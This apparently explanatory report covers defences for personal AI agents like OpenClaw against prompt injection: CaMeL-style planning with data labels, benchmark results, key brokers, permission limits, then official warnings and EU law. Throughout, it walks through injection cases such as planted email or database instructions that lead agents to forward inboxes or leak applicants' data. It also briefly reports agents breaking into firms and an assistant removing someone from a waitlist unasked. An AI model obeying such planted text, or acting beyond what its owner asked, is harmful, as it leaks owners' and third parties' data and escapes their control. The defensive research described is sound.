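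1. A planning model receives the owner's request and descriptions of the tools, but no email. It writes a short program that fetches the last email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email. The planning model never sees the email's text.
3. A second model reads the email and returns Bob's address. It can't call any tools, and its answer must have the form of an email address.
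4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Bob's address came from an email, so it carries an untrusted label.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a set of rules. Fetching mail is always allowed, but sending mail requires a trusted recipient. If the address isn't on the owner's trusted list, the interpreter can ask the owner.

Suppose the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox. Only the second model, which has no tools, reads this instruction. The program has no forwarding step, and nothing in the email can add one.

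Willison had proposed the two models in 2023, but without labels. The DeepMind researchers added the labels to catch an attack that his design still allowed, in which an attacker makes the second model return the wrong address and the correct plan then sends Bob's document to the attacker.

The design could also help with privacy. The planning model's provider receives only the request, so an owner could use a strong hosted model for planning and a small local one to read the mail.

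### How many tasks CaMeL can still do

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack accounts. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites an early result in which CaMeL completed 67% of tasks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL and similar defences reduce task completion on this benchmark by up to 30% compared with undefended agents, because their rules also block some harmless actions.

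*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on five models, using an adaptive attacker. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models it caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed.

Many of the lost tasks probably depend on text that the planning model isn't given. If an owner asks the assistant to do everything on a to-do list, the planner can't write the steps without reading the list. Such requests are also the most dangerous for an undefended assistant. With the small model GPT-4o-mini and no defence, fixed attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time when the request left the action open, and at most 63.9% when it was more specific.

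*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes what can happen when a planner tries to do such a task anyway. Told to read a file and follow its instructions, the planning model wrote a loop that could use any of the tools to do whatever the file asked. This gave whoever wrote the file the control that CaMeL is supposed to withhold. With the label rules off, attacks succeeded in this task, and 138 of 141 attacks in another category succeeded against MiMo-v2.5. With the rules on, every attack failed, but the assistant completed far fewer tasks. So separating the two models isn't enough to stop these attacks, and the rules that do stop them account for much of the drop in completed tasks.

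Someone also has to write those rules and keep them current for every tool, and the DeepMind researchers acknowledge that this burdens users. Tallam and Miller add that CaMeL trusts everything in the owner's request, including any text the owner pasted in from a stranger. They also describe leaks that labels on values may miss. For example, if a program requests a web page once for every unit of a secret number, the page's operator can learn the number by counting the requests.

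### Later designs

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole program before it runs, whereas CaMeL might reject the last step of a long task after the assistant has done the rest. CaMeLoT can find a forbidden payment in the plan, show the planning model the path that leads to it, and ask for a new plan. It treats loops cautiously, so it can reject some safe plans. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) relaxes a different restriction. It lets the model that reads untrusted text call some tools, and uses labels to limit which ones.

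An assistant that works by looking at a screen is harder to fit into this design, because it normally decides each click after seeing the last result. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches in advance for events such as a cookie banner. Their plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with five in AgentDojo, and the strongest models kept up to 57% of their normal performance. An attacker couldn't add steps to the plan but could still influence which branch the assistant took. In one attack, the assistant clicked an advertisement disguised as a cookie banner and was taken to the attacker's website.

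*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) extends the labels to persistent memory. In its example, a user asks an assistant on Monday to save the details of an invoice that contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday the user tells it to pay the invoice they discussed yesterday. The planner sees only a description of the saved item, not its contents. When the plan runs, it retrieves the account number, which still has the untrusted label it received on Monday.

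In SPA, each value has a level of confidentiality c and a level of integrity i, meaning how far the system trusts it. If the levels form a simple scale, a value made from two others gets the label

(max(c₁, c₂), min(i₁, i₂))

A summary of a private note and a stranger's email is therefore as private as the note and as untrustworthy as the email. A value v may go to a destination d only if

c(v) ≤ c(d) and i(v) ≥ i(d)

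Data can be sent to a destination only if the destination is cleared for data that private and the data is as trustworthy as the destination requires. A payment tool requires high-integrity data, so the assistant can't pass it the account number from the invoice.

But the same rule blocks legitimate invoices, because their account numbers also come from outside. With GPT-5.4-nano, SPA completed 53.0% of AgentDojo tasks without the label checks and 29.0% with them. The checks reduced attack success only from 0.4% to zero, because planning in advance had stopped almost all attacks. The test mainly used planted instructions, and Girrens and Wang acknowledge that it provides little evidence about delayed attacks through memory. The labels might help more against an attacker who only changes an account number.

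### Separate assistants for separate jobs

An owner can get some of the same protection without labels by using one assistant to read strangers' mail and another to handle payments. The two assistants need separate accounts, files and memories, because a stranger's instructions could pass from one to the other through a shared notes file.

Messages between the assistants can also reconnect them. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* with three agents that each used CaMeL without additional label rules. They asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, one of which contained a planted instruction, and the coordinating agent passed the summary to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so it also emailed the applicants' details to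 the attacker's address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels, so that the receiving planner sees only the instructions. In their tests on five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the separate channels. Owners who link ordinary assistants can approximate this fix by letting the assistant that reads mail pass on only predefined fields, such as an amount and a date, and no free text.

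### Keys the assistant never holds

A key broker is a separate program that keeps the access keys for services such as mail or GitHub. The assistant sends its request without a real key, and the broker adds the key before forwarding the request to the service. According to NanoClaw's documentation, its containers never hold raw keys.

If a broker keeps the key outside the container, a deceived assistant can't reveal it and malware inside the container can't copy it. But the assistant can still use the account. If instructions in an email lead it to forward the inbox, a simple broker will add the key to that request too. A broker gives more protection if it also limits which requests it completes, for example by letting the assistant read mail but not send it.

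### Lists of permitted destinations

A destination list restricts where the assistant can send data. NVIDIA's NemoClaw applies one to network addresses, but if the list allows a mail company's servers, the assistant can use them to email a thief as well as the owner's accountant. The mail tool therefore needs its own list of allowed recipients.

For an assistant that searches the web, Meta suggests allowing only addresses from trusted sources, and none that the assistant has built itself. This would block the picture-address trick, but it would also stop the assistant from filling in a search form by building the address for it.

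### Access that ends with the task

Owners usually grant an assistant access to a service once, for everything it may ever do there. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) warns that such long-lasting, reusable permissions make any abuse worse. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) recommends setting access for each task instead. For example, an assistant replying to an email would get only that email's thread and permission to send the reply.

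In *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* practitioners who use OpenClaw most often suggested limiting access to what a job requires (27% of suggestions). Better handling of keys and passwords made up 10%.

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a system that applies limits of this kind to both data and actions. When the agent reads an invoice, for example, it receives a short summary and a reference number, while a trusted store keeps the document. The reference expires and works only for certain destinations. To send the invoice, the agent submits a proposal, and a separate program carries it out only if the approval matches the exact recipient, session and document version. Changing the recipient afterwards invalidates the approval.

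With GPT-4o-mini, SecureClaw cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 31.5% to 0.6%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 70.1% to 60.8%. Ma and Schmid don't claim that every permitted action is what the owner wanted. A loosely written rule could still let a payment go to the wrong supplier.

The *AutoDojo* tests included Progent, a system that limits an agent's tool calls to those the user's request seems to need. On GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attacker succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent, compared with 52.4% when there was no defence. Progent lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by at most seven percentage points on any model.

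### A mail and invoice assistant in three configurations

Suppose an owner wants an assistant to summarise new mail every morning and file invoices from suppliers. An ordinary mail login would give it all three properties of the trifecta. Meta describes three ways to remove one of them from an email assistant, and the table adapts these to this job.

| Configuration | Attacks it stops | Attacks that remain | Tasks it loses |
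|---|---|---|---|
| Reads all mail but can't send or delete any; can only add files to one invoice folder | Forwarding the inbox, sending fraudulent mail, deleting messages | False statements in the summary, fake invoices in the folder | Replying to suppliers, looking things up online, clearing out junk |
| Reads mail only from approved senders; can reply and prepare payments | Instructions in strangers' emails | Instructions from a supplier's hijacked account, or in text that a friend forwards | Summarising the whole inbox, handling a new supplier's first invoice |
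| Reads and answers a separate mailbox used only for invoices; can't reach the owner's main mail or files | Theft of private mail and files | Leaks of other suppliers' invoices, fraudulent replies from the invoice address | Summarising the main inbox, comparing invoices with private messages or bank records |

In the configuration that can't send mail, the assistant still delivers its summary through a chat app, so the owner should turn off automatic image loading and link previews in that app. Approving senders works only if the mail service verifies who sent each message, because anyone can type a supplier's name into the "From" line.

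All three can still save a false statement to memory, such as a new bank account for the plumber. The note does little harm in the configuration that reads everything, but an assistant with access to the bank could later load it and send a payment to the wrong account.

Two assistants with separate memories would probably suit this owner well. One would summarise the main inbox but be unable to send anything, and the other would handle the invoice mailbox. Neither would have both the owner's private mail and a way to send it out. The owner would still make payments personally and check any new account number with the supplier by phone. If the owner wants one assistant to read all mail, answer it and pay the bills, none of the three configurations would work, and Meta's rule would require approval of the assistant's actions.

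### Whether a limited assistant is still worth having

Many people install OpenClaw because it can take on almost any errand, and these limits work by ruling some errands out. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by eleven researchers from companies and universities, which describes patterns that constrain agents and "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". The researchers consider this a worthwhile trade-off. An owner whose assistant refuses to pay a genuine invoice may disagree and switch the protection off.

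Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, reply that the usual comparison is unfair. Many real agents ask a person to approve every important action, yet tests of undefended agents count completed tasks but not those approvals. An agent with labels needs to ask only when an action would break a rule. The researchers therefore measure the share of tasks an agent completes with at most k approvals per task.

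On AgentDojo, basic labels reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering the share of tasks completed. Kolluri and colleagues also built an agent called Prudentia, which takes the rules into account when planning, and it reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. If an email lists ten things to do, Prudentia can ask the user once to vouch for the email instead of asking about each action. But a user who overlooks a malicious line in the email has then approved that too. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would approve the actions in successful tasks, so the measurements don't show how carefully real users would read the requests.

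The reply is convincing for products that already ask about every important action. It is weaker for OpenClaw, which by default runs commands without asking. Labels would add questions there, so the owner would gain safety but not convenience.

Better models may reduce the number of tasks lost. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their system lost fewer with more capable models, and only a modest number with the strongest. A planner that anticipates more situations can write a working plan without seeing the email. But no planner can anticipate an arbitrary to-do list, so the owner will still have to either approve the steps or take the risk for that kind of request.

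### What products had adopted by late 2026

The simpler measures have reached products first. *NanoClaw Adopts OneCLI Agent Vault* (Cohen, 2026) announced a key broker as NanoClaw's default in March. The broker can also apply access rules and request approvals. NVIDIA's *Network Policies* describes a destination list that is on by default in NemoClaw, although the "Personal" tier removes most of that protection. According to Kolluri and colleagues, GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot Chat, reads files on its own but asks before using other tools.

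OpenClaw has many of the features needed to limit what a deceived assistant can do, but leaves much of the setup to the owner. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* points out that its containers are optional. OpenClaw also has lists of permitted people and tools, but Eykholt and colleagues found that these can apply to the whole installation, one agent, one session or one tool, with complicated rules about which list takes precedence. An owner can easily write a list that allows more than intended, and an automatic audit may miss the mistake because it can't determine what the owner intended.

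CaMeL and the systems that build on it are still mainly research software. Outsiders can't check whether Meta's own consumer agent, Muse, follows the Rule of Two.

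## Official warnings, restrictions and legal duties

In early March 2026, Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office computers. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report, relies on anonymous sources and doesn't name the body that issued the notices. The industry ministry and the commission that oversees state-owned companies didn't immediately answer Bloomberg's questions.

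### China's restrictions and subsidies

Some notices banned certain employees, including staff of state banks, from installing OpenClaw on office computers or on personal phones that used the company's network. One source said the ban also covered the families of military personnel. Other notices only required prior approval, so the Tom's Hardware headline *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* is stronger than the evidence. Several notices told staff who had already installed OpenClaw to inform their superiors for a security check and possible removal. Tom's Hardware also mentions a separate warning from China's central bank about AI in finance.

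Chinese agencies gave their reasons in public warnings the same week. On 10 March, the national computer emergency response centre called OpenClaw's default security settings weak and warned of stolen logins, accidentally deleted data and malicious plugins, according to TechNode's *China cyber emergency center flags security risks in AI agent OpenClaw* (2026). Bloomberg's reporters add their own interpretation that there was also a political reason, because Beijing treats data as a matter of national security.

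A day later, the industry ministry's vulnerability platform published "six dos and six don'ts", according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026). Huanqiu's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!* (2026) carries the full text, in which the platform advises users to install only current official versions, keep the assistant off the public internet, never run it from an administrator account and leave detailed logging on. For financial trading, the platform lists memory poisoning as a risk and recommends an emergency cut-off in case the assistant keeps placing orders.

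The platform also advises against any skill that asks the user to download a ZIP file, run a shell script or enter a password. This would rule out many of the fake setup steps on ClawHub. Its advice not to read untrusted documents is much harder to follow, because an assistant that handles mail reads them all day. The text sets no penalty for ignoring these recommendations. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) reports that on 22 March the emergency response centre and an industry association added guidelines for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers.

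Meanwhile, local governments in cities including Shenzhen and Wuxi offered start-ups subsidies worth millions of yuan to build on OpenClaw. The two policies are compatible because the notices protect the state's own computers and the subsidies go to private companies. But the subsidies encourage wider use of software that the emergency response centre considers insecure by default.

### Advice to ordinary owners

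On 12 February, the Dutch data-protection authority warned of serious security risks in OpenClaw and similar agents. The Dutch state secretary for economic affairs repeated the warning in an answer to parliament in April, urging people to be very cautious and not to use such assistants on systems with private or confidential data (Aerdts, 2026). Following this advice rules out letting OpenClaw read email, one of the main reasons to install it.

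Singapore's advice leaves more room for using the assistant. Its media and technology regulator published IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) on 14 May, and two weeks later the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) turned it into separate lists for individuals and organisations. Individuals should:

- keep OpenClaw off devices that hold sensitive data, and keep passwords and financial records out of its reach
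- run it from an account with few privileges
- install skills only from trusted sources
- require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible steps
- update promptly and change access keys regularly.

The agency tells organisations to use several agents with narrow access instead of one with broad access. It also tells them to rebuild a compromised agent from a known-good copy and check its persistent memory, because a restart isn't enough. The list for individuals omits these recovery steps, although a private owner whose assistant has saved planted text needs them just as much.

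Other agencies have published similar warnings, but not all the warnings are independent. ThaiCERT's *OpenClaw* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, draws on a blog post by the security firm Malwarebytes and repeats Microsoft's recommendations. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner has also issued a statement, according to CUHK's *Beware of agentic AI security risks*.

In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has so far dealt mainly with companies. An early ICO report lists the risks of AI agents, including the amount of personal information an assistant gathers in one place, but the ICO's *Next steps* warns readers not to treat it as guidance. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the ICO opened a six-week call for evidence on agents and said it had questioned OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about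 recent tests and deployments.

### Whether the owner answers for the assistant

An assistant isn't a legal person, so nobody can sue it, and anyone it harms must find a person or company to hold responsible. This is settled, as is the general rule in most legal systems that people who carelessly cause harm must pay for it. How courts will apply that rule to an assistant's owner is a matter of opinion.

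Aerdts lists unclear responsibility for an assistant's acts among the risks but doesn't cite a rule that settles who is responsible. In the best-known ruling on a similar question, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims tribunal held the airline responsible for false information from its website chatbot. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and a company that offers a chatbot to its customers isn't in the same position as a private owner of an assistant.

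In the gym-booking case, the owner asked for a better place on the waitlist and didn't tell the assistant to remove anyone. A court might excuse an owner who couldn't have foreseen such a step, or it might decide that anyone who lets software act through their account should supervise it. The case for requiring supervision gets stronger as official warnings accumulate, because an owner who gave the assistant every permission against published advice would find it harder to argue that they had been careful.

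An owner may want to recover the cost from whoever made the software, but OpenClaw's MIT licence disclaims liability. In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for certain harm from defective products, including software, even if they weren't careless. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but not to open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Covered harm includes injury, damaged property and destroyed private data. A mistaken payment alone wouldn't qualify. An owner might therefore have a claim against a company that sold the assistant, but probably not against the OpenClaw Foundation.

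### Other people's messages and the household exemption

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity". If this exemption covers the assistant, a friend of the owner can't use the GDPR to make the owner delete messages the assistant has stored. How far the exemption extends to AI assistants is not settled.

The regulation's preamble gives private correspondence and address books as examples of household activity. An assistant that sorts its owner's personal mail on the owner's computer seems close to both. But the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the household exemption narrowly. It denied the exemption to a woman who had described people from her church on a public web page (*Lindqvist*, 2003) and to a man whose home security camera also filmed the street (*Ryneš*, 2014).

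Both rulings concerned an older law with nearly the same wording. By their reasoning, an owner would probably lose the exemption if the assistant published a friend's messages on Moltbook. The exemption doesn't cover a freelancer's use of the assistant to handle clients' mail.

It's less clear what happens when a private owner's assistant sends a friend's message to a hosted model. The owner's purpose is still personal, but a company now has the message too. According to the GDPR's preamble, companies that provide the means for household processing must still follow the regulation. So the model's provider can have duties to the friend even if the owner has none.

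The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (4 December 2026) points out that people who write to someone with an agent probably don't know that the agent can read their messages. Several companies had planned to train models on private messages collected through agents, and the Commission obtained commitments that they wouldn't. It considers such training a breach of the GDPR, although a court could disagree. The statement addresses companies and doesn't discuss what private owners of agents owe to friends who write to them.

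### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices. It distinguishes manufacturers, which supply products commercially, from open-source stewards. Stewards are organisations that give lasting support to free software intended for commercial use and play a main role in keeping it viable.

| Who | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
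| Manufacturer | Report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents | 11 September 2026 |
| Manufacturer | Assess risks, meet the security requirements and fix vulnerabilities, normally for at least five years | 11 December 2027 |
| Steward | Keep a written security policy, cooperate with authorities and report the same kinds of event where it is involved in development | 11 December 2027 |
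| Contributor to a project run by someone else | None | – |

Only the manufacturer's reporting duty in this table is in force in December 2026. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an exploited vulnerability and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The manufacturer must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The duty also covers products already on the market.

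The European Commission confirms that stewards don't face administrative fines under the Cyber Resilience Act. Manufacturers face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of yearly turnover, according to BCLP's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act’s Obligations* (2026).

The OpenClaw Foundation appears to be a steward because it looks after free code that companies build products on, though this is an inference, not an official decision. Under the act's preamble, published on EUR-Lex, software counts as intended for commercial use if the companies that build it into their products regularly contribute to or fund it. NVIDIA, which builds NemoClaw around OpenClaw, has contributed engineers.

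The foundation would become a manufacturer if it charged for OpenClaw. Offering optional paid support wouldn't by itself make it one, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's July guidance. But under the Act's preamble, charging more than cost for technical support may be a sign of commercial activity. The guidance isn't binding, so a court could take the preamble's stricter view.

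Under the act, a company that sells an installable assistant built on OpenClaw is a manufacturer. Its whole product must comply, including the OpenClaw code inside it, but the company doesn't have to make OpenClaw itself compliant. From December 2027, the act also requires a secure default configuration. A seller that kept OpenClaw's defaults, with the sandbox off and commands running without approval, would probably struggle to meet that requirement.

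It's unclear whether a successful prompt injection counts as an exploited vulnerability that a manufacturer must report. OpenClaw's trust model normally excludes attacks that only fool the language model, but a project's policy doesn't determine a company's legal duties. The act's definition requires reliable evidence that an attacker exploited a vulnerability without the system owner's permission. An email that makes an assistant send out private files could meet that definition if regulators accept that the language model's weakness is a vulnerability in the product.

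### One company behind a closed assistant

With a closed consumer assistant such as OpenAI's Dots or Meta's Muse, one company sets the defaults and ships the updates, so regulators know whom to contact. The Irish commitments show how a few companies' decisions can protect many users and the people who write to them. People who run OpenClaw choose their own settings and model providers, so no single company could make the same commitments for all of them.

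The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover every closed assistant. It covers an app that the user installs, but not a program that runs remotely and that the user reaches only through a browser, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. If the installed app needs the manufacturer's own servers to work, the act also covers those servers, according to its text on EUR-Lex.

The EU's AI Act can apply to both kinds of assistant. Aerdts explains that it sets strict requirements for assistants in listed high-risk uses, such as grading pupils. Providers must make clear that assistants dealing directly with people are AI. Companies behind the most capable general-purpose models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, so these duties can apply to a hosted model even when the assistant's owner reaches it through OpenClaw.

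The EU is considering formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into four firms, including Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The investigations could begin in December and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such incidents.

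### Whether volunteers should carry these duties

The case for sparing volunteers is that they give their code away and earn nothing from it to pay for audits or lawyers. If the law placed full duties on whoever wrote the code, a programmer could become legally responsible because an unknown company had copied it. Some would probably stop publishing, and the people who rely on their work would lose updates. Even the lighter role of steward causes uncertainty. *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act* (Rybczynska, 2025), written for the Eclipse Foundation, which supports open-source projects, noted that no law had formally defined the role before and that many questions remained about its responsibilities.

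On the other hand, a security flaw does the same damage whether or not anyone paid the programmer. A project's publishers also choose its default settings and can change them for every new installation. OpenClaw is also more than a hobby project, since Tencent pays full-time maintainers and OpenAI employs its founder. Under the act, though, such support doesn't by itself make a project commercial.

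The act puts most of the burden on companies that earn money from the software, which seems fair when such a company exists. But people who install OpenClaw directly from the project have no manufacturer to hold responsible. From December 2027, the project's foundation will probably have to keep a security policy as the software's steward, but it could do so and still ship OpenClaw with the sandbox off.
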